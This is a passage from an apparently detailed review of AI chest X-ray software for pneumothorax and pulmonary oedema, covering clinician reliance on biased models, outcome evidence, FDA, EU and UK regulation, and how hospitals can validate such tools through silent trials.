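*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 simulation, could not measure over-trust because it showed doctors only correct software output. In the simulation, 231 doctors who work in Turkish emergency departments judged 20 upright chest X-rays before and after seeing the software's marks. On films with a subtle pneumothorax, the doctors at first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the marks, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these cases (62%).

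In the study, the share of subtle pneumothoraces counted as captured rose from 55% to 85%. But a case counted if the doctor had recognised it at first or ordered a CT afterwards, so the share could not fall even if a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis.

The best evidence on how clinicians respond to wrong output comes from a randomised trial with written cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included a chest X-ray and laboratory results. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without predictions, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three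 with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model worsened clinicians' performance by about four times as much as the ordinary model improved it. On these numbers, clinicians would do worse overall with a model than without it if it were biased for more than about one patient in five. The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, although some showed the model relying on irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

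This trial also comes closest to testing oedema software in use, since mistaking pneumonia for heart failure can lead to the wrong treatment. The participants were not intensive-care specialists, and they could not re-examine a patient or ask a colleague. A bedside team might catch more of the errors, but it might also be busier and check less.

Alarm fatigue occurs when staff receive so many useless alerts that they stop responding to real ones. Studies of pneumothorax software have seldom measured it, so the evidence is indirect. In the Turkish simulation, doctors did not order a CT after 38% of the correct alerts on overlooked cases, even though they had seen no false alarms.

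Even with a high positive predictive value, a tool can cause alarm fatigue if clinicians already know about most of the correctly flagged cases. The predictive value was about the same in Cleveland (73%) and at Northwestern (72%), but Cleveland's software flagged 11% of films and Northwestern's fewer than one in a thousand. If the team was already treating two thirds of the pneumothoraces that Cleveland's software correctly flagged, only about one flag in four would have identified a pneumothorax that needed attention. Northwestern's program was designed to filter out such cases using patient records, but six of its flags did not meet its criteria because the patient's location and earlier X-ray reports had not yet reached the system.

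If the program filters out patients who have just had chest surgery, it will not alert anyone when a drain blocks and the lung collapses again.

### Treatment and survival

No completed randomised trial appears to have measured whether software that detects pneumothorax or pulmonary oedema prevents deaths, speeds up chest drain insertion or reduces days on a ventilator. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) reviewed AI tools for a wider group of patients and called their real-world clinical impact unclear.

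One large non-randomised study, *Impact of Deep Learning-Based Computer-Aided Detection and Electronic Notification System for Pneumothorax* (Oh, Yang and colleagues, 2024), measured time to treatment using 603,028 chest X-rays from an 818-bed general hospital. In May 2022, the hospital introduced detection software for all chest X-rays. For 33 attending doctors and their residents, it added an automatic alert that went to the radiologist and the treating doctor at the same time. Another 155 doctors had the software without the alert. The study compared the change in treatment times between the two groups, which removes any trend that affected both equally.

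Patients whose doctors received alerts got oxygen 144 minutes sooner than expected from the trend in the other group (95% confidence interval 10 to 278). The time until a doctor removed the air with a needle or a drain did not change significantly (estimate 14 minutes later, confidence interval 35 minutes sooner to 64 minutes later). If alerts do speed up this treatment, they probably do so by no more than about half an hour on average.

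The oxygen result is of little use in intensive care, where ventilated patients already receive extra oxygen. It could also be a chance finding, because it was the only significant result among several treatments tested. The result for drains is less discouraging than it looks, because many pneumothoraces need no drain and doctors may already have been treating the large ones quickly. A hospital-wide average could also hide a benefit for a few patients whose X-rays would otherwise have gone unread until morning.

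AuntMinnie's *AI detects pneumothorax after lung needle biopsies* reports a better outcome in a different setting, among patients with a pneumothorax after a lung biopsy. Of these patients, 2% needed a drainage catheter when doctors used the software, against 5% when they did not. But the software also helped doctors find more of the small pneumothoraces, which seldom need a catheter, and counting these lowers the percentage even if the number of catheters stays the same. The mean time from X-ray to catheter was 25.2 hours with the software and 26.5 hours without it.

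The trial most likely to answer the question for intensive care is under way in Taiwan. Its protocol randomly assigns 18 intensive care units to work with or without software designed to detect pneumothorax and misplaced breathing and feeding tubes. The main outcome is death in hospital from any cause. Other outcomes include time to a chest drain and length of stay, but not days on a ventilator. The researchers plan to collect data on about 10,900 patients from January 2026 to December 2027.

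The trial may be too small to detect an effect on survival. The protocol's expected fall in deaths, from 28% to 25%, is large for software whose target conditions affect only some of the patients. Each group has about nine units with roughly 600 patients each. Patients on the same unit share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and 600 of them provide less information than 600 unrelated patients. With the protocol's assumed intraclass correlation of 0.01, the usual correction divides the sample by 1 + 599 × 0.01, or about 7, which leaves the equivalent of about 780 unrelated patients in each group. The chance of detecting the expected fall in deaths would then be just under 40%, compared with the protocol's target of 80%.

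The researchers may change the main outcome after a pilot phase, for example to the time staff take to detect a misplaced tube, because many deaths in intensive care are unrelated to what an X-ray shows.

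## What regulators require before sale

To sell pneumothorax software in the United States, a company has to convince the FDA that the software is about as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. It usually does so with stored X-rays, and it does not have to show that the software gets patients treated sooner or saves lives. The EU and the UK use different procedures but do not require a trial of patient outcomes either.

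### The American route

US law sorts medical devices into three classes (Federal Register, 2025). Class I devices need only meet general rules, such as those on registration and labelling. Class II devices, including software that detects pneumothorax, must also meet "special controls" that the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices, which include many life-sustaining devices, require full premarket approval.

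Before selling a class II device, a manufacturer normally has to submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The FDA clears the device if it finds the device "substantially equivalent" to a product already legally on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older product.

US federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2080 sets the controls for triage software. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, reproduces them with the clearance documents for GE's Critical Care Suite. Triage software may notify clinicians that an image needs reading soon, but it may not mark a location on the original image or remove an image from the reading queue. Every case must still receive the usual reading.

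The manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limitations, test it under a protocol fixed in advance, and show that it provides "effective triage". The test set must include enough cases from each important subgroup, such as patients with associated diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance in that subgroup with a confidence interval. The labelling must summarise these results and describe situations in which the software may fail.

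This wording seems to cover chest drains, since a drain can greatly distort a network's results. But neither GE's public summary nor that of its competitor Annalise-AI reports sensitivity separately for patients with and without a drain. The companies may have sent the FDA these figures, but a hospital choosing a product cannot see them.

The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity. Annalise's summary, republished by Innolitics, gives the benchmark for this type of product as an AUC above 0.95, with sensitivity and specificity above 80%. A product that missed nearly one pneumothorax in five could therefore pass. The regulation requires neither CT as the reference standard nor a separate test in intensive care.

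### Critical Care Suite in 2019

The FDA cleared Critical Care Suite, the software later used in Cleveland, in August 2019 after a 266-day review. GE had tested it on 804 frontal chest X-rays from two North American sites. Three radiologists set the reference standard. The predicate device was HealthPNX, made by Zebra Medical Vision.

| | Critical Care Suite | HealthPNX |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.961 | 0.983 |
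| Sensitivity, all pneumothoraces | 84.3% | 93% |
| Sensitivity, large | 96.3% | Not assessed |
| Sensitivity, small | 75.0% | Not assessed |
| Specificity | 93.5% | 93% |

GE's test set contained 376 films with a pneumothorax. The percentages imply that the pneumothorax was large in about 164 films and small in 212, and that the software missed 6 of the large ones and 53 of the small ones.

Critical Care Suite missed 16% of pneumothoraces and HealthPNX missed 7%, yet the FDA found them substantially equivalent. Substantial equivalence does not require a new product to match its predicate on every measure. Both products had an AUC above 0.95, and Critical Care Suite's sensitivity of 84.3% was above the 80% benchmark. Both only notify a radiologist, who will read the film anyway, so a miss should delay the diagnosis rather than prevent it. GE argued that the remaining differences raised no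 new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA accepted the comparison.

HealthPNX may not be the better detector, because each company tested its software on its own films. If about 85% of the pneumothoraces in GE's test had been large, Critical Care Suite would also have reached 93%. Without HealthPNX's results by pneumothorax size, nobody can tell whether it is more sensitive or was tested on easier cases.

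The evidence for "effective triage" was weak. The regulation's example of what a manufacturer might show is a shorter time to review. GE measured how long an X-ray took to reach the hospital's archive, which averaged 42 seconds whether the software was on or off. It cited published estimates that films without effective prioritisation wait about 7 to 9 hours for a report, and argued that flags would cut this drastically, but it did not time any radiologists. In Cleveland, the median wait for comparable films without the software was about three hours, so there was less time to save than in the estimates GE cited.

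The X-ray machine also shows the radiographer a message listing the films the software has prioritised, but only 15 minutes after the examination ends. GE states that the message is not meant to inform any clinical decision. The clearance therefore does not support using the software as a bedside alarm, although the radiographer is often the first person who could pass on a warning.

### From 84% to 60%

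In routine use in Cleveland, the software's sensitivity was 60%. It missed about 670 of the roughly 1,700 films that showed a pneumothorax, compared with about 270 expected from GE's test results. Chance cannot explain the difference, since the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in GE's test was 80.6%.

A larger share of small pneumothoraces could explain only part of the lower sensitivity in Cleveland, because GE's results predict a sensitivity of 75% even if every case had been small. The small pneumothoraces in Cleveland must also have been harder to detect than those in GE's test. This is plausible because many were probably remnants of pneumothoraces that staff had already drained. A radiologist who knows from the previous day's film where the air was can report a trace that three radiologists looking at a single film might not have counted.

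The software also raised fewer false alarms in Cleveland, flagging 3.4% of films without a pneumothorax compared with 6.5% in GE's test. Either the hospital used a higher threshold or its films tended to get lower scores. If scores for films with and without a pneumothorax follow bell curves of equal width, this shift alone would lower sensitivity from 84% to about 76%, roughly a third of the gap in sensitivity between GE's test and Cleveland.

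Image quality may explain some of the remaining difference. All the Cleveland films came from portable machines, while GE's test included films taken from back to front, which usually requires a patient who can stand. GE reports "consistent performance" across back-to-front and front-to-back films but publishes no figures. Sensitivity was 89% for moderate to large pneumothoraces in Cleveland and 96.3% for large ones in GE's test, though the size categories may not match.

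The true gap may be wider, because the Cleveland reference standard favoured the software. An intensive care unit estimating how many cases the software would miss should start from the Cleveland figure, because it comes from consecutive portable films, many of them taken in intensive care.

### The second clearance, as a reading aid

In May 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Critical Care Suite that outlines a suspected pneumothorax and displays a confidence level while the clinician reads the X-ray. This use falls under a different regulation, 21 CFR 892.2090, which requires evidence that people read images better with the software than without it. Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Pneumothorax Detection AI Algorithm* reproduces the clearance documents.

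The predicate this time was BoneView, which detects fractures. GE argued that both products use deep learning to mark findings on X-rays and that the difference in disease did not affect safety. A fracture detector's accuracy is not evidence that a product can detect pneumothorax, so the clearance depended on GE's own reader study, in which ten readers assessed 400 of the 804 films from the 2019 test.

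| Readers | Gain in AUC with the software (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 14.5 | 7.0 to 22.0 |
| Radiologists | 2.4 | −1.0 to 5.7 |
| All other readers | 17.5 | 9.6 to 25.4 |
| Nurse practitioners | 24.1 | 1.2 to 47.0 |

Average sensitivity rose from 67.4% to 83.7% and specificity from 76.6% to 89.0%. Emergency doctors, internists and nurse practitioners gained most, while the radiologists' gain could be due to chance. This is encouraging for a unit where the treating doctor often looks at the film first, but GE lists no intensive-care specialists among the readers. Each profession also had very few readers, which is reflected in the wide interval for nurse practitioners.

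The outline is a poor guide to the size of a pneumothorax. When the software detected a pneumothorax, the outline covered at least part of the affected area 98.1% of the time, but it matched the reference in all three regions of the lung (top, side and bottom) only 67.8% of the time. In about a third of detected cases, it left out a region with free air or included one without any.

The second clearance added no independent evidence on how much the software misses, because GE reported the software's accuracy on the same 804 films. Sensitivity was again 84.3%, and specificity was 93.2%, equivalent to one more false alarm. GE's 2023 summary does not mention the 60% from Cleveland, which Bera had reported the year before.

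### Annalise and the choice of threshold

The FDA cleared Annalise's triage software for pneumothorax and tension pneumothorax in February 2022. The company tested it on 949 patients' X-rays from four sites in a US hospital network. Of these, 413 showed a pneumothorax, including 123 with signs of tension. At least two radiologists labelled each film, and a third settled disagreements. The AUC was 0.979 for pneumothorax and 0.988 for tension pneumothorax.

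Annalise published results for three thresholds. The table gives the missed cases and false alarms calculated for 1,000 films, 30 of which show a pneumothorax. The last column applies the published sensitivities to the 123 tension cases in the test.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed per 1,000 films | False alarms per 1,000 films | Tension cases not identified as such |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
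| Favours sensitivity | 96.6% | 84.1% | 1 | 154 | 5 of 123 |
| Balanced (default) | 93.9% | 92.2% | 2 | 76 | 7 of 123 |
| Favours specificity | 89.1% | 95.7% | 3 | 42 | 20 of 123 |

Moving from the strictest setting to the default adds about 24 false alarms for each additional pneumothorax found, and moving from the default to the most sensitive setting adds about 97. A hospital that considers one missed pneumothorax as bad as 50 false alarms should therefore keep the default.

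The strictest setting would increase the number of unidentified tension cases from 7 to 20. The software might still flag some of them as ordinary pneumothoraces, but a hospital that gives tension cases higher priority would not give it to these.

These sensitivities probably overstate performance in intensive care. Annalise found its cases by searching the original radiology reports, so the test would have included few pneumothoraces that the first radiologist had missed. Some of the films were supine, but the public summary does not report results for them separately.

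*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Detection of Pneumothorax...* (Hillis and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of Annalise's software on 985 films from four US hospitals, with a sensitivity of 94.3% and a specificity of 92.0%. This test and the first are so similar in size, origin and results that they may share many films, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

Annalise rated its software a "moderate" concern, reasoning that a failure could cause minor injury. A missed tension pneumothorax can kill, so this rating makes sense only if somebody reads every unflagged film promptly. Unflagged films wait longer when flagged ones are read first, although the company states that the software never lowers a film's priority.

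### A foundation model reaches the market

In September 2026 DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the US imaging company RadNet, announced FDA clearance for Chest XRay, a reading aid that marks suspected abnormalities. DeepHealth describes it as one of the first chest X-ray products based on a foundation model to gain clearance (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). A foundation model is a network trained on a large collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks.

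*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) lists four categories of finding that the software marks: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and the root of the lung, and abnormalities of the pleural space. Pneumothorax belongs to the last category, which normally also includes pleural effusion, so a good result for the whole category could hide a poor one for pneumothorax. Neither report of the clearance gives a sensitivity for pneumothorax.

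In February 2025 the FDA cleared a similar product, ChestView US, made by the French company Gleamer (FDA, 2025). DeepHealth has since acquired Gleamer, according to AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth secures FDA clearance, CE marking for neuro, prostate AI*. In a study of 240 cases republished by Innolitics, ChestView raised emergency doctors' AUC for pleural abnormalities by 0.127 and radiologists' by 0.034. Nothing published with DeepHealth's new clearance establishes that the two products share a model, so these gains cannot be attributed to DeepHealth's product.

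A broad model makes it easier to add new findings, but none of the products described here lists pulmonary oedema among its findings. FDA documents for another triage tool, qXR-PTX-PE, list only pleural effusion and pneumothorax.

Such models may soon run on the X-ray machine itself. GE HealthCare announced on 1 December 2026 that it intends to work with DeepHealth on this (Imaging Technology News, *GE HealthCare, DeepHealth Expand Relationship in X-ray Imaging*, 2026).

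### The petition to skip FDA review

On 22 October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai, which has a direct interest in the outcome, asked the FDA to exempt many radiology products from the 510(k) requirement. An FDA record from March 2026 lists Harrison-AI Medical as the new name of Annalise-AI.

The exemption would have covered triage software, reading aids and two related types of device. A company with one cleared triage product could have sold further triage products without FDA review. For the other three types, one clearance under any of their regulations would have been enough. The special controls would still have applied, and companies would have had to train users, publish more information and monitor their products after sale.

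Under these terms, a company with a cleared fracture detector could have launched a pneumothorax reading aid after deciding for itself that its evidence was good enough. GE also used a fracture detector as its predicate in 2023, but the FDA examined GE's reader study before the product went on sale.

Harrison.ai bases its case on access in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its response to the decision, citing a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. It also says that AI assists with about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks, far below the share in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and blames regulation. The 510(k) process takes time, but hospitals may also hold back because nobody pays them extra for using the software or because they doubt that it helps.

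The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, replied on 24 February 2026 with its members' objections to the petition and ten conditions in case the FDA granted it. It did not ask the FDA to reject the petition outright. Members feared that the work of checking products would shift to hospitals, and that small practices could not afford it. Exempt products would also no longer have public 510(k) summaries, the source of the figures for GE and Annalise.

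The College wanted exemptions limited to products close to those a company had already cleared. It said a clearance for software that reads chest X-rays should not cover software for chest CT, and a clearance for a narrow network should generally not cover a foundation model. It also asked for public summaries of each product and compulsory participation in a national registry.

The College argued that tests of the software alone might replace reader studies if only people qualified to read X-rays unaided could use exempt products. The radiologists in GE's study did gain little from the software. But this change would weaken the evidence for intensive care, because such tests cannot show whether a tired doctor at the bedside will accept the software's correct marks and reject its false ones.

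The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the exemption. It pointed out that the petition covered entirely new products, including ones with novel designs, and that there are still few prospective trials of such software.

The law gave the FDA 180 days to respond to the petition, until about 20 April 2026, after which it would have counted as granted. The agency denied the petition in a letter dated 1 April. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, adds that the agency believed it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

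The FDA's most telling evidence came from its own reviews, which Carey quotes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the agency cleared no application for one type of detection software without first putting it on hold. The reasons always included problems with the test methods or results. Many of the manufacturers already had a similar product on the market, so experience with one product had evidently not prevented mistakes with the next. The holds do not show how many of these products would have harmed patients, and the FDA chose which product type to cite.

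The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA replied that a patient's true diagnosis may remain unknown until the error has done harm. For example, if the software and the radiologist both miss a pneumothorax on a supine film, nobody will learn of the mistake from that film.

The FDA recommended predetermined change control plans instead of an exemption. In these plans, a manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This helps with updates to a cleared product, but a company that wants to enter a new field must still apply.

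### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) has applied since May 2021. It requires a manufacturer to compile a clinical evaluation of its own product, but does not require a predicate. For all but the lowest-risk class, a private inspection organisation called a notified body must approve the product before it can carry the CE mark.

Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule could put a tool that detects tension pneumothorax in class III, but chest X-ray products generally have class IIa or IIb certificates. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and performance only for class III and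 implantable devices, so European hospitals often have less published information about a product than American hospitals do.

Software sold under the older EU directives can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer met certain deadlines and has not changed it significantly. European rules also leave more room than American ones for software to work alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit announced a CE mark for ChestLink. When ChestLink classifies a chest X-ray as normal, it issues the report without a radiologist reading the image, which American triage software may not do.

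The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for medical software that a notified body must assess. They cover the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act as passed applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028. Under either date, a product on sale at the end of 2026 does not yet have to comply. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

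Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the older EU directives. Under those rules, much diagnostic software falls into the lowest class, and its manufacturer can certify it without outside review. Manufacturers can use either the British UKCA mark or a CE mark. Under legislation from 2023, Great Britain accepts CE marks until 30 June 2030 if they fall under the current EU regulation, and until 30 June 2028 at the latest if they fall under the older directives. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

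A British hospital can learn little from a CE mark about how many pneumothoraces a tool will miss. All nine tools in the Oxford comparison had CE marks, but their sensitivities on the same films differed widely.

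## Testing a tool in the hospital before it goes live

A hospital has to test a product on its own images before anyone acts on a flag, to find out how many pneumothoraces the product will miss in the hospital's patients. Staff decide what the tool is for and which misses they will not accept. They collect consecutive films, choose a reference standard and fix the threshold, then run the software on new patients' films without showing the results to the treating clinicians. They then compare the results with limits they wrote down beforehand.

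### The job and the unacceptable miss

The claim that a tool "detects pneumothorax" is too vague to test. A testable claim for an intensive care unit might be that the software moves supine films with a new pneumothorax to the front of the reading queue, while a radiologist reads every other film within four hours. The unit might also define an unacceptable miss, such as a pneumothorax deeper than 35 millimetres in a ventilated patient who has no drain. If the unit later wants to send the flags to nurses' phones, it needs another test, because false alarms would then interrupt nurses.

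The UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine (FICM, 2025) advises units to check that their planned use of a tool matches the manufacturer's stated purpose, and to consider solutions that do not involve AI. If routine films wait because nobody reads them at night, as in Cleveland, changing the night rota might help more than software.

For pulmonary oedema, the tool might be used to show whether a patient's lungs are getting wetter. The test then needs pairs of films from the same patient, and the unacceptable error might be reporting a change of two grades in the wrong direction.

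### Collecting the films

The safest sample is every eligible film taken between two dates. People who pick films by hand tend to choose clear ones, which leaves out the rotated patients, cropped corners and skin folds that cause many of the errors.

The count should also include films that the software rejects. If it rejects 5% of films with a pneumothorax and detects the pneumothorax on 95% of the rest, its sensitivity in the unit is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A manufacturer that leaves out rejected films would report 95%.

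One pneumothorax can appear on several days' films. Software that recognises it on Monday will probably recognise it again on Tuesday, so the second success adds little information. The main analysis should therefore use only the first film that shows each new pneumothorax. The hospital also has to make sure that the manufacturer did not train or adjust the software on any of the test patients' images (data leakage).

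### Choosing the reference standard

Radiology reports are the easiest reference standard to obtain, since every film already has one, but they omit whatever the radiologist missed. In the test by Niehoff and colleagues, routine reports mentioned only 7 of 10 pneumothoraces. Suppose a hospital has 100 pneumothoraces, its reports mention 70, and the software finds 55 of those 70 and 5 of the other 30. The software's true sensitivity is 60%, but measured against the reports it is 55/70, or 79%, and the five cases that only the software found count as false alarms.

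CT shows far more than the film, but doctors order it only for some patients, which can make the software's measured sensitivity too low or too high. Suppose a unit has 40 large pneumothoraces, of which the software finds 95%, and 60 small ones, of which it finds 45%. Its overall sensitivity is 65%. If doctors drain 30 of the large ones immediately without a scan, and CT covers the other 10 large ones and 30 of the small ones, the measured sensitivity falls to about 58%. If doctors instead order CT mainly when they see something suspicious on the film, the scanned cases are the more visible ones and the measured sensitivity is too high. A delay between film and scan also causes errors, because air can appear or drain away in the meantime.

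A panel can reduce both problems. Two radiologists who do not know the software's results examine each film alongside any CT, ultrasound, later films and treatment notes, and a third settles disagreements. They should also record the size and position of any pneumothorax, and whether they can see it on the film even in hindsight.

At one minute per film, two radiologists would need about 680 hours in total to read all 20,300 films required by the calculation below in this way. The panel can save time by reading only the films that the software flagged, those whose report, CT or treatment record suggests a pneumothorax, and a random sample of the rest.

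Suppose the software flags 624 of 10,000 films and the panel confirms 60 pneumothoraces among them. The panel confirms another 30 on unflagged films where a report or CT mentioned one. It then reads a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining 9,346 films and finds one more. That one case represents about nine in the remaining films, so the estimated total is 99 and the sensitivity about 61%. Finding one case in 1,000 is compatible with anything from none to about 52 in the remaining films, so the true sensitivity could lie between 42% and 67%. Without the random sample, the hospital would report 67%, the top of that range.

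Software can help find cases that reports omit. *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, published by the European Society of Radiology, describes a commercial system that compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports. It flagged so many discrepancies that an external radiologist had to sort the important ones from the trivial. Such a system cannot find a pneumothorax that both it and the radiologist missed, so the panel still needs the random sample.

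### How many cases are enough

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of true cases, whatever the total number of films. To estimate a sensitivity *Se* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / *d*²

cases. For an expected sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0009, or about 203. If 1% of films show a new pneumothorax, the hospital has to collect about 20,300 consecutive films. A unit that takes 30 a day would need 22 months.

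| Expected sensitivity | Cases needed for ±3 points | Cases needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 203 | 73 |
| 85% | 545 | 196 |
| 60% | 1,025 | 369 |

A hospital that plans for a sensitivity of 95% but measures 60% will get a less precise result than it expected. The formula also slightly understates the uncertainty near 100%, where the interval extends further below the estimate than above it. For example, if the software finds 193 of 203 cases (95%), an exact calculation gives an interval of about 91 to 98%.

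Good software can still fail by chance, even when the test has enough cases to give a precise estimate. If the hospital requires the lower end of that interval to be above 90%, the software may miss at most 11 of the 203 cases. A product with a true sensitivity of 95% would miss 12 or more, and so fail, about one time in three. More cases would reduce that risk.

Software that misses nothing in 100 cases could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 3% and *n* at 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same miss rate as the full calculation.

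Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because films without a pneumothorax are plentiful. Ten thousand of them are enough to estimate a specificity of 94% to within half a percentage point.

Severe oedema is rarer than pneumothorax in some collections. The Aachen radiologists graded congestion as severe on 0.3% of films, so a hospital with a similar mix would need about 16,700 films to find 50 severe cases.

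### Adding old cases

Few hospitals will wait 22 months, so most enrich the sample. For instance, they take every pneumothorax from the past five years and add a random selection of films without one. This can give a fair estimate of sensitivity and specificity if both groups resemble the patients the tool will be used on. If staff find the old cases by searching reports, the sample again lacks those that radiologists missed. The films without a pneumothorax should come from the same wards and years, because films from healthier patients cause fewer false alarms.

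An enriched sample cannot show directly what proportion of flags will be correct on the ward. If software with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94% reads 200 films with a pneumothorax and 200 without, it raises 190 correct flags and 12 false ones, a positive predictive value of 94%. On a ward where 1% of films show a pneumothorax, the same software has a positive predictive value of 14%, and at 3% the value is 33%. A hospital can calculate these values for itself only if it knows how common new pneumothoraces are on its own films, and many hospitals do not know this.

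A sensible plan is to measure sensitivity on old cases, which provide enough pneumothoraces to do so, and then run a silent trial on consecutive patients to count how many flags staff would receive and how many would be false.

### Fixing the threshold

The hospital should choose the threshold before the test, based on how it weighs misses against false alarms, using films that are not in the test set. If staff instead pick the threshold that gives the best results on the test set, those results will overstate how well the tool performs.

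If a hospital has 20 films showing pneumothorax and sets the threshold just low enough to flag all 20, sensitivity on those films is 100%, however good or bad the software is. But the next pneumothorax is as likely as any other to have the lowest score of the 21, so it has a 1 in 21 chance (nearly 5%) of falling below the threshold.

Many products have a fixed threshold, which the hospital can only accept or reject. Whether or not the threshold is fixed, staff should record it together with the software version, because an update can change the scores.

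### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, a frozen version of the software runs on live data, as specified in *STEP* (2026), a paper on testing software for tissue slides. Clinicians cannot see the output, so the radiologists' reports stay independent of it, unlike in Cleveland.

Running a tool live also reveals technical faults that tests on stored images miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses ultrasound to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On held-out images from the original collection, it had an AUC of 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys at the same hospital, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The program flagged every kidney, so its specificity was zero, but its sensitivity was 100%, and checking only for missed cases would not have revealed the failure.

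The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right. Adding age and side to the program had almost no effect. The main cause was that the training images had been JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUC to about 0.85.

Kwong and colleagues then retrained the program and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidneys, because images used to repair a program can't fairly test it. The AUC was 0.91. They had set the threshold to catch 90% of cases on earlier images, but on the new ones it caught 97%, with a specificity of only 54%. The result was more false alarms, but on another hospital's images the same threshold might miss more cases.

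At Northwestern, patient data that arrived late led to some unwanted flags. A test on archived records would not have revealed this problem, because every field in them is already filled in. During a silent trial of X-ray software, staff should therefore also log how many films reach the program, how many it rejects and how long each result takes.

Testing the tool silently carries an ethical risk, as the case of the Northwestern patient who went home with a large pneumothorax illustrates. A hospital can limit this risk by asking a doctor outside the treating team to review each flag that the report does not explain, and to phone the ward if the finding is real. The doctor should record the original report before phoning, so that the call does not change the reference standard.

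### Silent trials of chest X-ray software

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial Annalise product silently for a year at five UK National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites to test whether it could identify normal films that radiologists might safely read later. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult chest X-rays as normal and the rest as abnormal. Its sensitivity for abnormal films was 97% and its specificity 35%, measured against the radiologists' reports.

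The published percentages imply that about 750 of the films the software classified as normal had an abnormal report. Experts reviewed the disagreements and discarded 412 because the text-mining program that sorted the reports had mislabelled them. If all 412 were among those 750, as seems likely, more than half of the software's apparent misses were errors in the reference standard. A hospital that relied on automatic labels could reject a good product because of such errors.

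The experts counted 31 clinically significant misses, which Storey and colleagues give as 0.05% of all the films. For a hospital deciding whether to read "normal" films later, the relevant rate is 31 of the 12,422 films that would wait, which is 0.25%, or one in 400. The true number of misses may be higher, because an expert review of disagreements leaves out findings that both the software and the radiologist missed. Such a review can also only improve the software's figures, since every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement.

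The potential gain is modest. The software and the radiologists both classed the film as normal in 18.5% of cases. In intensive care, where few films are normal, this share would probably be much smaller.

The silent trial at Northwestern is more relevant here because it tested pneumothorax detection, but cases accumulated slowly. Huang and colleagues report that the 12 hospitals produced 33 reference cases in 11 weeks. At that rate, collecting 203 cases would take well over a year. At the measured sensitivity of 73%, estimating sensitivity to within 3 percentage points would require nearly 850 cases, which would take more than five years to collect.

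NHS hospitals also use silent running to prepare for deployment. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool that first ran in "shadow mode", in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. Staff used the results to choose the settings and to write the safety case, the document that explains how an NHS organisation will control the risks of new health software.

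Silent trials vary a good deal in practice. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. The review also found no formal guidelines for conducting them. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is writing guidelines, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

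### Results for each subgroup

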